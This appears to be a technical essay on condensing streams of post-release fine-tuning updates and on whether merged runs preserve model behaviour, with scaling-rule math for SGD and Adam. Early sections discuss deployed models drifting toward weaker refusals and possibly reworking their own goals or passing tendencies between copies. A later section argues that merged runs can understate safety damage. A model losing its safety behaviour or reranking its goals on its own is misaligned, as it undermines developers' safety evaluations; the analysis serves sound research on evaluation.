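# Condensing a stream of fine-tuning updates: update size, frequency and data order

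## What an update stream is and what condensing it would mean

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Most developers fix the weights before they release a model, and conversations with users don't change them until the next version. A few keep training after release. They collect feedback from users, adjust the weights, release the result and begin again. The code-editor company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a new version as often as every five hours.

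At that pace a model receives 432 updates in 90 days. A laboratory that wanted to know how the model would behave on day 90 could in principle run all 432 in advance. But each update needs fresh conversations, a way to turn them into a training signal, the training and a round of tests, so the laboratory would much rather run about 20.

An update stream is the sequence of fine-tuning updates that a deployed model receives, each built from recent feedback. Condensing the stream means replacing it with fewer, larger or reordered updates on the same or equivalent data. The condensing factor *k* is the number of original updates that one condensed update replaces, so condensing 432 updates into 20 gives a *k* of about 22. The full sequence is the reference run, and the shorter training meant to replace it is the condensed run. The laboratory hopes to preserve the model's values. Here, "values"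 means stable tendencies in what the model favours, refuses or pursues, measured by its behaviour over many prompts, and implies nothing about an inner life.

### Why values might move during deployment

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a coding assistant that refuses some security questions. Users push back, most with legitimate reasons, and training on user satisfaction gradually makes the assistant more willing to answer. This happens without an attack because every update changes the same weights that hold the safety training.

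The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* generalizes the worry ("continual learning" means learning from a stream of new data). Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks and remove those that reward bad habits. After release, the model is trained to do well at whatever tasks users bring, which can reward bad habits, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their hours. The essay also expects some models to rework their own goals. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these goals conflict. It might respond by ranking one above the others, and it would keep that ranking if its learning persists. Finally, copies of a model that share memories or weight updates could pass tendencies to one another, which at present mostly requires people to carry prompts from chat to chat.

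These are arguments, supported by analogies and a few suggestive cases. The essay notes that several researchers disagree with its view of what triggers the reworking of goals. Measurements of a model's values before and after months of updates would be much better evidence, and condensing would provide a way to run those months with little compute.

Many agents, however, now learn without any change to their weights. They write notes or keep records of past attempts, and the software around the model adds the relevant text to its context next time. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as managing this context. With fixed weights and an external memory, the agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Mistakes are also easier to undo this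 way, because a developer can delete a bad note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that repeated fine-tuning is expensive, risks damaging general abilities and offers no reliable way to roll back an error.

The reply shrinks the set of systems to which the question applies, but does not empty it. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two routes on 109 tasks in four environments. Keeping past attempts in the context raised mean success from 28.8 to 49.4 percent, and adding weight updates raised it only a little further, to 51.6. Yet the combination was the best of everything they tried, and the weight updates helped restore checks that the context-only agents had begun to skip. A developer competing on performance has some reason to do both. (The study measured task success and is silent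 on values.)

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines learning in agents as a change to the weights, to the persistent state of the surrounding software, or to both. Here, condensing applies only to the weights. If an agent also keeps a memory, a condensed run of its weight updates would leave out the changes to that memory.

### What happens in one update

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on some examples and low when it does well. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise it fastest, so a gradient step moves the weights a little the other way:

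$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g(\theta; D)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the batch of examples used in this step, $g$ for the gradient averaged over the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. One update in a stream may contain a single gradient step or thousands.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and the formula above is the simplest one. Common optimizers, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives a half-life formula, by which a gradient's contribution to an average halves in about 7 steps if the average retains 0.9 of its value at each step, and in about 700 if it retains 0.999. A description of the stream therefore has to include whether the developer carries these averages from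 one update to the next or resets them, and a condensed run has to make a matching choice.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the main kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already capable model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Data are on-policy if the current version of the model generated them and stale if an earlier version did.

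DPO and RL usually keep the model near a fixed reference model, and RL typically does this with an explicit penalty on distance from it. If each update in a stream uses the latest release as its reference, the model can move a short distance 432 times. A condensed run whose only reference is the original model could end much closer to it for that reason alone.

Low-rank adapters raise a similar problem. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For the language model GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank $r$, limits the range of changes the adapter can express. If a developer folds each finished adapter into the weights and starts a new one, twelve updates can add up to a change of rank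 $12r$, which one adapter of rank $r$ cannot in general reproduce.

### Forgetting and path dependence

Condensing a stream of fine-tuning updates is not trivial, because the result of training depends on the size and order of the updates. An account balance, by comparison, is the same however the money is divided into deposits and whatever order they arrive in.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behaviour caused by later training on something else. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, describe a language model trained on news up to 2017. Updating it on newer articles improved its predictions for 2018 and 2019 by 10 percent but worsened them for earlier years by 5 percent, which made the model worse overall when all years were weighted equally. Retraining on all the data, old and new, avoids this but takes much more compute. Marek, Cho and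 colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, note that models can also lose safety behaviour. They also show that replay, which takes little compute, can prevent forgetting. A small model that learned four arithmetic and sorting tasks in turn lost the earlier ones completely, but it kept all of them when its training included examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself. Condensing a stream that contains such replay probably does less harm than condensing one that does not.

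Path dependence is the broader notion that the final model, or its response to further training, depends on the order and manner of training as well as the data. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis trace it to the optimizer's running averages, the order in which examples arrive, and the route through weight space. Even without running averages, a step on data A followed by a step on data B can produce a different model from B followed by A, because the first step changes the weights used to compute the second gradient.

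*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) gives a small example from DPO, in which a number called β controls how strongly training holds a model to its reference. One set of runs trained for 200 steps with β at 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Both ended at the same β, but the average score on a logic measure over five random seeds was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second. The second set also trained for twice as long, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the earlier β from that of more training.

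### The operations on a stream of twelve updates

An example stream has twelve updates, each a single gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ on 100 pieces of feedback. Six batches (C) concern coding, and six (R) concern requests that the model refused or might have refused. In the reference run, users talk to the newest model, their feedback forms the next batch, and the developer takes one step on that batch and releases the updated model.

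| Run | Order of training | Gradient steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | C1, R2, C3, C4, R5, C6, R7, R8, C9, R10, C11, R12 | 12 at $\eta$ | nothing |
| Merged, *k* = 3 | (C1 R2 C3), (C4 R5 C6), (R7 R8 C9), (R10 C11 R12) | 4 at $3\eta$ | the weights at which training computes each gradient |
| Released less often | as in the reference run, with a release only after steps 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 12 at $\eta$ | the feedback itself |
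| Grouped | C1, C3, C4, C6, C9, C11, R2, R5, R7, R8, R10, R12 | 12 at $\eta$ | what precedes and follows each batch |
| Grouped and merged, *k* = 6 | (all six C), (all six R) | 2 at $6\eta$ | the order and the weights at each gradient |

Merging pools the data of *k* updates and takes one larger step, usually with a learning rate *k* times as high (the linear scaling rule). The merged run computes the gradients for C1, R2 and C3 all at the starting weights, whereas in the reference run the weights have already moved once before R2 and twice before C3. This difference should hardly matter when steps are small enough. Marek and colleagues found some evidence of this in small language models: at low learning rates, the number of steps needed to learn a second language to a fixed standard was inversely proportional to the rate. However, they measured loss on the new language, which is much easier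 to match than a pattern of refusals.

Updating less often leaves every step small and changes which model users talk to. Suppose step 1 stops the model from adding needless comments to code. In the reference run, users stop complaining about comments, and the later batches are about other things. If the model is released only after step 3, users talk to the original model until then, so C3 is full of the same complaints and training keeps correcting a habit that the current weights no longer have.

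Reordering keeps the examples and changes their sequence. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) distinguishes this from curriculum learning, which it defines as choosing which examples the model sees. The distinction matters here because a condensed run that drops or reweights feedback changes the data as well as the order. Grouping is reordering that puts similar examples together, often for convenience. A merged step on (C1 R2 C3) balances coding against refusals in a single update, whereas the grouped run trains on coding alone for six steps and then on refusals alone for six. The grouped run therefore ends on refusals and gives the model more opportunity to forget what it learned earlier.

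The table assumes that the twelve batches already exist before they are merged or grouped. This holds for a laboratory with the logs of a finished stream, which can vary one thing at a time. When a laboratory wants to forecast a stream, the feedback for update 300 does not exist until some model has talked to users, real or simulated. If the laboratory merges 22 updates, it also has to collect 22 updates' worth of feedback from one model, so merging also makes the data stale.

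Logs record what users said to the reference model, so they do not change in response to the condensed model. A condensed run on logs probably keeps most of the pressure that users' tasks put on a model, because that pressure is largely in the data. But some effects depend on models learning from what they or other copies wrote, including spread between copies and any reworking of goals that builds on the model's own earlier conclusions. Logs can carry the results of this feedback from the reference model, but the condensed model's own outputs do not feed back into its training.

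### Three meanings of "the same end point"

Suppose the laboratory has both a reference run and a condensed run and wants to know whether they ended in the same place. The strictest test is whether their weights are identical. Identical weights guarantee identical behaviour, and also an identical response to any further training if the optimizer's running averages match too. But this test is too strict to be useful, because swapping two units inside a network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) does not use raw distance between weights as the main evidence of difference for this kind of reason.

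The usual aim is for the two models to have the same measured behaviour, meaning that they refuse, comply and choose at the same rates over a large set of prompts, within a stated margin. This fits the definition of values given above, and it is what the laboratory wanted to learn about day 90. However, the comparison is only as good as the prompts, and matching averages can hide differences, since two models that each refuse 10 percent of requests may refuse different ones. The margin should also be no smaller than the retraining floor, which is the variation in behaviour between reference runs that differ only in their random seed. A gap between condensed and reference runs that is smaller than this floor cannot be attributed to condensing.

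The same response to further training is a standard between these. It is stricter than matching behaviour because the two models must agree now and after each later update, when both receive the same updates. A low-rank adapter with one number in each factor shows how models can match in behaviour but respond differently to training. One adapter has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, and another has $B = 2$ and $A = 0.5$. Both products are 1, so the two models answer every prompt identically. After one gradient step at learning rate 0.1 on a loss that rises by 1 for each unit of the product, the first adapter's product falls to 0.81 and the second's to 0.585.

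How much this matters depends on how the laboratory will use the condensed model. If it only wants to describe the model at day 90, matching behaviour is enough. If it wants to continue training from the condensed model for the following 90 days, or to find out how easily a user with fine-tuning access could remove the model's refusals, matching behaviour may not be enough, because two models that agree on every prompt may still respond differently to further training.

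## Merging many small updates into one large one

In the example stream of twelve updates, the merged run takes four steps at learning rate $3\eta$ and the reference run takes twelve at $\eta$. The factor of three follows the linear scaling rule, which comes from large-scale training, where developers use big batches to spread work over many processors. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument for the rule that also shows where the rule should fail. The argument is about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain gradient step without running averages.

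### Where the linear scaling rule comes from

Suppose both runs start from weights $\theta_0$ and use the same $k$ batches $D_1, \dots, D_k$, all of equal size. The reference run takes $k$ steps and computes each gradient at the weights that the previous step produced:

$$\theta_k = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} g(\theta_{j-1}; D_j)$$

The merged run pools the batches and takes one step at learning rate $k\eta$. The gradient of the pooled batch is the mean of the $k$ separate gradients, so the two factors of $k$ cancel:

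$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 - k\eta \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} g(\theta_0; D_j) = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} g(\theta_0; D_j)$$

The two results differ only because the merged run computes every gradient at $\theta_0$. If the gradient on each batch barely changes while the weights move through the $k$ steps, the two runs end with nearly the same weights. Goyal and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They expect it to fail early in training, when a network changes rapidly, and whenever $k$ is too large. They handle the early phase with a warm-up, a period of lower learning rates. An update stream starts from a trained model, so a large $k$ is probably the bigger worry.

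A Taylor expansion gives the approximate size of the error. Let $\lambda$ be the curvature of the loss along some direction, meaning how much the gradient changes per unit of movement. Each small step shrinks the gradient a little, but the merged run doesn't include this shrinkage, so over $k$ steps it moves too far by a fraction of about $(k-1)\eta\lambda/2$. With $\eta\lambda = 0.01$ and $k = 10$, that is 4.5 percent.

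Even when the gradient is steady, two details can make the merged run differ from the reference run. The first is that updates contain different amounts of feedback. The reference run gives each update equal weight, so the merged run should average the $k$ gradients instead of pooling all the examples, which would give larger updates more weight. The second is which quantity to multiply by $k$. Goyal and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss on the data is not the same as multiplying the learning rate if training also includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The same applies to a penalty on distance from a reference model, because scaling up only the feedback would make the penalty relatively weaker.

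### A loss with one weight

The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$ has its minimum at zero and its gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. After $k$ small steps, $(1-\eta\lambda)^k$ of the starting distance remains. After one merged step, $1 - k\eta\lambda$ remains. With $\eta\lambda = 0.01$:

| $k$ | Distance left after $k$ small steps | Distance left after one merged step |
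|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.081 | −1.5 |

At $k = 10$ the merged and reference runs are nearly identical. At $k = 100$ the merged run lands exactly on the minimum, while the reference run still has over a third of the distance left. At $k = 250$ the merged step overshoots and ends further from the minimum than it started. After three such steps, the run is 3.4 times its starting distance from the minimum, on the opposite side. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) uses the same factor to recover the classical stability limit, which requires the learning rate times the curvature to stay below 2. For a merged run, $k\eta\lambda$ must stay below 2.

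A real network has many directions with very different curvatures. Suppose a second direction is 100 times flatter, so that $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$. In that direction, 250 small steps leave 0.9753 of the distance and one merged step leaves 0.9750, so merging is nearly exact there even though it fails badly in the steep direction.

Merging is therefore accurate along flat directions of the loss and fails first along steep ones. The largest safe $k$ depends on which directions affect the behaviour the laboratory wants to preserve. If a model's refusals depend on a steep direction, a $k$ that reproduces its coding ability could still fail to reproduce its refusals.

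### What merging does to gradient noise

A batch of feedback from 100 users gives an estimate of the gradient, and another 100 users would give a different estimate. Let $G$ be the true gradient, averaged over all the feedback the model might receive, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The average gradient over a batch of $B$ independent examples then has mean $G$ and covariance $\Sigma/B$.

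The linear scaling rule leaves the total amount of noise unchanged. Each small step adds noise with covariance $\eta^2\Sigma/B$, so $k$ steps add $k\eta^2\Sigma/B$. The merged step has a learning rate of $k\eta$ and a batch of $kB$ examples, so it adds the same amount, $(k\eta)^2\Sigma/(kB)$. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a continuous-time model of SGD leads to the rule for this reason. Merging logged updates matches the reference run even more closely, because the pooled batch contains the same examples and therefore the same sampling error.

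Noise also determines how large a batch is worth using. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out which step size lowers the loss most for a given batch:

$$\epsilon_{\text{opt}}(B) = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the best step size for a gradient without noise, and $B_{\text{noise}}$ is the noise scale, the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, the best step size grows in proportion to the batch, which matches the linear rule. When the batch is much larger, more data hardly improves the gradient estimate and the best step size stops growing. For example, if the noise scale is 2,000 and each update has 100 examples,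 merging 10 updates multiplies the best step size by 7, and merging 100 multiplies it by only 17.5.

The critical batch size is the batch size around which this change happens. Training at this size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. The useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet classification to millions of time steps for agents playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale rose during training.

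Goyal and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with batches of 256 images in 29 hours on 8 processors. With batches of 8,192 and the linear rule ($k = 32$), they reached the same accuracy in one hour on 256 processors, and the training curves matched closely after the warm-up. Accuracy fell rapidly with batches larger than about 8,000 images.

However, the critical batch size describes how fast training can lower the loss when the learning rate is tuned for each batch size, whereas a condensed run has to reproduce a reference run whose learning rate is already fixed. If that rate is very low, $k\eta\lambda$ can stay small even for batches far above the critical size, and merging will still be accurate. If the reference run already takes steps near the stability limit, there is no room to merge even two updates.

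### The scaling rule for Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam, for which the linear rule is often wrong. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves each weight by $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. Merging updates changes $v$, and therefore the step length, even if the learning rate stays the same.

For a single weight with true gradient $G$ and gradient variance $\sigma^2$ between examples, $v$ settles near $G^2 + \sigma^2/B$ at batch size $B$. If noise dominates, $\sqrt{v}$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, so pooling $k$ batches divides it by $\sqrt{k}$ and makes the merged step $\sqrt{k}$ times as long at the same learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ then covers the distance of $k$ small steps. If the signal dominates, $v$ is about $G^2$ at any batch size and every step has a length of about $\eta$, so covering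 the same distance takes a learning rate of $k\eta$, as in the linear rule.

Between the extremes, let $r = BG^2/\sigma^2$ be the ratio of signal to noise in one small batch. The learning rate $\eta'$ that makes the merged step cover the right distance satisfies

$$\frac{\eta'}{\eta} = k\sqrt{\frac{r + 1/k}{r + 1}}$$

For $k = 10$, the factor is 3.2 when there is almost no signal, 4.3 at $r = 0.1$ and 7.4 at $r = 1$. Since $r$ differs from weight to weight, no single learning rate is right for every weight.

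The averaging constants need to change too. Adam's $\beta_2$, often 0.999, is the fraction of $v$ kept at each step, and $\beta_1$, often 0.9, is the same for $m$. A merged run takes fewer steps over the same data, so each step should keep less of the old averages. Malladi and colleagues replace each constant $\beta$ with $1 - k(1-\beta)$, which turns 0.999 into 0.990 at $k = 10$. But it turns 0.9 into 0, which means no averaging of gradients at all, and any larger $k$ gives a meaningless negative number. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) avoids this by raising each constant to the power $k$, which gives 0.990 and 0.35 at $k = 10$. The paper notes that this adjustment matters much less in practice than the learning rate.

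Malladi and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the square-root rule. Take any sufficiently smooth measurement of the model. Its average over many small-batch runs and its average over many large-batch runs differ by at most $C(1+k)\eta^2$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\eta$. The average probability of refusing a fixed set of prompts could be such a measurement, so in principle the guarantee reaches values as well as loss. It is weak comfort for a laboratory, though. The size of $C$ for a language model is unknown, and the bound concerns averages over runs, so it says little about one particular model. For Adam the proof also leaves out an initial phase of training, and a condensed run of 20 steps might spend most of its length in that phase. (In their experiments the rule worked without this restriction.)

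The guarantee assumes that noise dominates. Malladi and colleagues show that when the signal is much stronger than the noise, no approximation of this kind can exist for RMSprop, a close relative of Adam. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of scaling rules, ranging from one that preserves the signal's contribution to $v$ to the square-root rule. An update stream could fall anywhere in this range. Feedback on a mixture of unrelated tasks is noisy, but if thousands of users make the same complaint, their gradients point in similar directions and the linear rule fits better.

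Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *Batch size invariant Adam*, propose a variant of Adam that avoids the choice. Standard Adam averages the gradients over the whole batch and then squares the result, whereas their variant squares the gradient of each small batch and then averages the squares. This keeps $v$ at the level it had in the small steps, so multiplying the learning rate by $k$ gives the right distance again if the gradient is steady. They report that results stayed the same across batch sizes in many more settings than with the square-root rule. A laboratory that merges logged updates could adopt this variant easily because it already has the small batches separately.

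### Recent measurements in language models

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size of two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, in an experiment close to condensing. They continued training from a partly trained model several times, each time multiplying the batch size by some $k$ and the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, and training on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The critical batch size was the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes.

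The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both models. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Using the noise scale to choose $k$ for a language model could therefore be far too cautious, at least for loss.

Large developers already increase the batch size during training, relying on growth in the useful batch size. According to *LIBRA* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 trained with batches that grew from 4 to 16 million tokens, and MiniMax-01 went from 16 to 128 million. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier finding that the critical batch size depends mainly on the total amount of training data, growing as roughly its 0.47th power. Doubling the data raises the critical size by about 39 percent. These figures come from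 pretraining, the long initial training on general text. A fine-tuning stream has far less data but starts from a trained model, so it's unclear whether the figures should be higher or lower there.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is more direct. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with Adam, using between 64 and 4,096 prompts per update and eight answers per prompt. When they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the number of prompts per update, the runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts improved at nearly the same rate per answer used for training, even though the 1,024-prompt run took one-sixteenth as many steps as the 64-prompt run. The runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts did not follow this pattern.

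The size of the gradient suggests why. Up to 1,024 prompts, the gradient shrank almost in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, as expected if noise dominates. It shrank more slowly at the largest batches, which suggests that signal had begun to matter. The learning rate also had to change with the batch size. When the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts at a fixed learning rate, it took 67 percent more answers to reach the same score.

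Training is less sensitive to its settings when batches are small. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. With a batch of 1, the loss stayed close to its best over the whole range of learning rates and averaging constants they tried, but with large batches it rose sharply when any setting was off. They explain that a large step relies on a prediction of the loss far from the current weights, the same difficulty as in the one-weight example. A merged run will therefore probably be more sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate than the stream it replaces.

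They also found that the best learning rate grew only about threefold from a batch of 1 to a batch of 1,024, while the square-root rule implies a factor of 32. Other studies disagree about how much the learning rate should grow, as the table shows. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate grows slightly faster than the square root of the batch size, and that the best loss is nearly constant across batch sizes. *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* (2024) found that with Adam the best learning rate first rises and then falls as the batch size increases.

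| Source | Training | Range of batch sizes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | image classification, SGD | 256 to 8,192 images | proportional to the batch |
| Li and colleagues | reinforcement learning, Adam | 64 to 1,024 prompts | square root of the batch |
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* | pretraining | 256,000 to 2 million tokens | batch to the power 0.56 |
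| Marek and colleagues (2025) | pretraining of a small model, Adam | 1 to 1,024 sequences | about threefold in total |
| *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling* | Adam-style optimizers | small to large | rises, then falls |

Differing goals may explain part of the disagreement. Most of these studies looked for the learning rate that gives the lowest loss at each batch size, but a condensed run needs the one that best reproduces its reference run. The two rates can differ, so a laboratory should treat any of the rules as a starting point and test a few learning rates against a short stretch of the reference run.

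### Taking many local steps and then combining them

A less drastic way to merge is local SGD, in which several copies of a model start from the same weights, each copy takes $H$ steps on its own data, and the average of their weights becomes the next starting point. DiLoCo, a version for language models, treats the average displacement of the copies as a gradient and applies a second, "outer" optimizer to it, usually with momentum (a running average of earlier displacements). Both methods are designed for training across distant data centres, which exchange weights every $H$ steps instead of gradients at every step.

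With a stream of 100 updates, the laboratory might divide the stream into four groups of 25, train a copy of the model on each group at the original learning rate, and add the four displacements together. In the one-weight example with $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, each copy covers 0.222 of the distance to the minimum, so together they cover 0.889 and leave 0.111. The reference run leaves 0.366 and a single merged step leaves 0, so local steps come closer to the reference run than full merging does, but are still far off. If the laboratory averaged the displacements instead of adding them, 0.778 of the distance would remain, the same as after only 25 updates.

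Local steps preserve the effect of each update on later updates in the same group, but lose the effects of groups on each other, including any effect of group order. They save more elapsed time than compute, since the copies still take 100 steps in total.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with ordinary training for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with $H = 30$. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 percent higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies at 10 billion parameters, it was 0.19 percent lower. They also varied $H$ from 1 to 300. The loss was highest at $H = 1$. Above that, it rose with $H$, but more slowly in larger models. They chose the batch size separately for each method, and runs with several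 copies did best with larger batches than ordinary training, so the differences in loss reflect the larger batches as well as the less frequent combining.

DiLoCo with a single copy had a lower loss than ordinary training at every model size and worked better with large batches. That helps a developer who wants a better model. But a condensed run is meant to show the laboratory how the reference model would turn out, so it misses its target if its final loss is lower than the reference run's.

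Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, found that much of the increase in loss from local steps has a cause other than the copies drifting apart. They trained models of 178 and 512 million parameters with up to 96 copies. With 96 copies, the loss was higher than in ordinary training by 12 percent when the copies used AdamW, a common form of Adam, and by 2.1 percent when they used an optimizer called SPlus. The choice of optimizer mattered even when each copy took just one step before averaging, which left no time for drift. In the smaller model with 64 copies, AdamW's loss rose from 2.88 to 3.16 with one local step and to 3.21 with 30, though the outer optimizers also differed.

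With Adam, averaging updates computed separately can give a different result from taking one step on the averaged gradient, because Adam transforms each gradient before the updates are averaged. When it has little history, Adam resembles an optimizer that uses only the gradient's sign. If two batches give gradients of 3 and −1 for a weight, such an optimizer takes a full step on their average of 1. If two copies of the model process the batches separately, they take full steps in opposite directions, which average to zero. With plain SGD, the two procedures agree exactly for one step from shared weights. With Adam, the choice between combining gradients before the optimizer step and combining weight changes after it can matter more than the number of local steps.

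### Loss curves and values

Nearly all of this evidence is about loss or accuracy. None of these experiments on batch size or local steps compared the resulting models' refusals, honesty or preferences. Li and colleagues note that runs can meet their standard of equal performance while learning different policies (ways of answering).

Results from Merrill and colleagues give a small reason for caution about relying on training loss. They trained OLMo 1B with a small batch, with a batch that doubled twice during training, and with a large batch. Compared with the small-batch run, the growing batch took 43 percent fewer steps and the large batch took 75 percent fewer, and both ended pretraining with a lower training loss. But on the correct answers to a set of question-answering tests, the small-batch run had the lowest error (1.011 bits per byte), followed by the growing batch (1.032) and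 the large batch (1.057). Merrill and colleagues consider performance on these tests broadly comparable, and with one run per setting the differences could be chance. Still, training loss did not predict how the runs ranked on these tests, and it may be a weaker guide to refusals, which are less closely related to it than exam questions are.

Whether merging preserves values depends partly on how sharply safety behaviour changes as the weights move, and findings on this conflict. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safety behaviour depends on a small set of directions in which slight movements do great damage. This sensitivity is different from $\lambda$ in the one-weight example, which was the curvature of the training loss. The loss on coding feedback can be nearly flat along a direction in which refusals change sharply. Merging would then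 place the weights quite accurately along that direction, but a small remaining error could have a large effect on behaviour.

Their theory also implies that merging can hide damage. They assume that the gradient of a harmless task, such as coding, at first has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The curvature of the task's loss then bends the training path towards those directions, so the drift grows with the square of training time and the damage with its fourth power. A single merged step uses only the first gradient, so it misses the bend completely.

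Several merged steps can reproduce most of the damage that many small ones cause. If the pull towards the sensitive directions grows in proportion to the distance travelled, then replacing $n$ small steps with $m$ merged ones, where $k = n/m$, produces a fraction $k(m-1)/(n-1)$ of the drift. The fraction of the damage is the square of that. Two merged steps in place of twelve would show about 30 percent of the damage, and 20 in place of 432 would show about 91 percent. If the theory is right, a heavily merged run would make the deployed model look safer than it will be.

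Other findings suggest that the loss surface tolerates more merging, at least at first. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training leaves this surface flatter than before, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates the steepness again in some of the later layers. If so, the safe $k$ would shrink as the stream goes on, and a laboratory should merge less later on. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the loss surface of Llama-3 8B Instruct before and after fine-tuning. It changed by 1.46 percent for harmful content and 20.37 percent for general data. This might mean that gradients on harmful requests stay steady enough to merge, but the comparison covers only a few directions through a very large space.

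A laboratory can choose $k$ without settling this dispute. It can run one block of $k$ small updates, compute the gradients on the same batches at the weights before and after the block, and measure how much the gradients changed along the directions that most affect refusals. If they hardly changed, the assumption behind the linear rule holds for that block.

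## Learning-rate schedules, restarts and curricula

The merged runs described so far take every step at the same learning rate, but most developers vary the rate during training. They raise it from near zero over the first steps (the warm-up) and lower it towards the end (the decay). This pattern is called the learning-rate schedule, and it determines how much each example counts in the final model. A condensed run with a different schedule from its reference run can therefore end with different weights, even if it takes the same number of steps on the same feedback in the same order.

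### How much each example counts

Take the loss with one weight again, but give the example at step $t$ its own minimum $x_t$, so that its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(\theta - x_t)^2$. A gradient step moves the weight part of the way towards that minimum:

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda\, x_t$$

Every later step shrinks what this step contributed. After $T$ steps, $\theta$ is a weighted average of its starting value and the minima of all the examples, and the share of example $t$ in that average is

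$$c_t = \eta_t\lambda \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1-\eta_s\lambda)$$

An example's share grows with the learning rate at its own step and shrinks with the learning rates of all later steps. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) derives this formula and uses a version of it to predict which parts of the training data a language model retains best.

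With 300 examples and a constant rate of $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, the last example has a share of 1 percent and the first has a share of $0.01 \times 0.99^{299}$, about 5 percent as large. If the rate instead falls linearly to zero over the 300 steps, the last example has almost no share because its step is tiny. The first example causes a large step, but the 299 later steps shrink its effect. The largest share, 0.35 percent, goes to examples about 42 percent of the way through.

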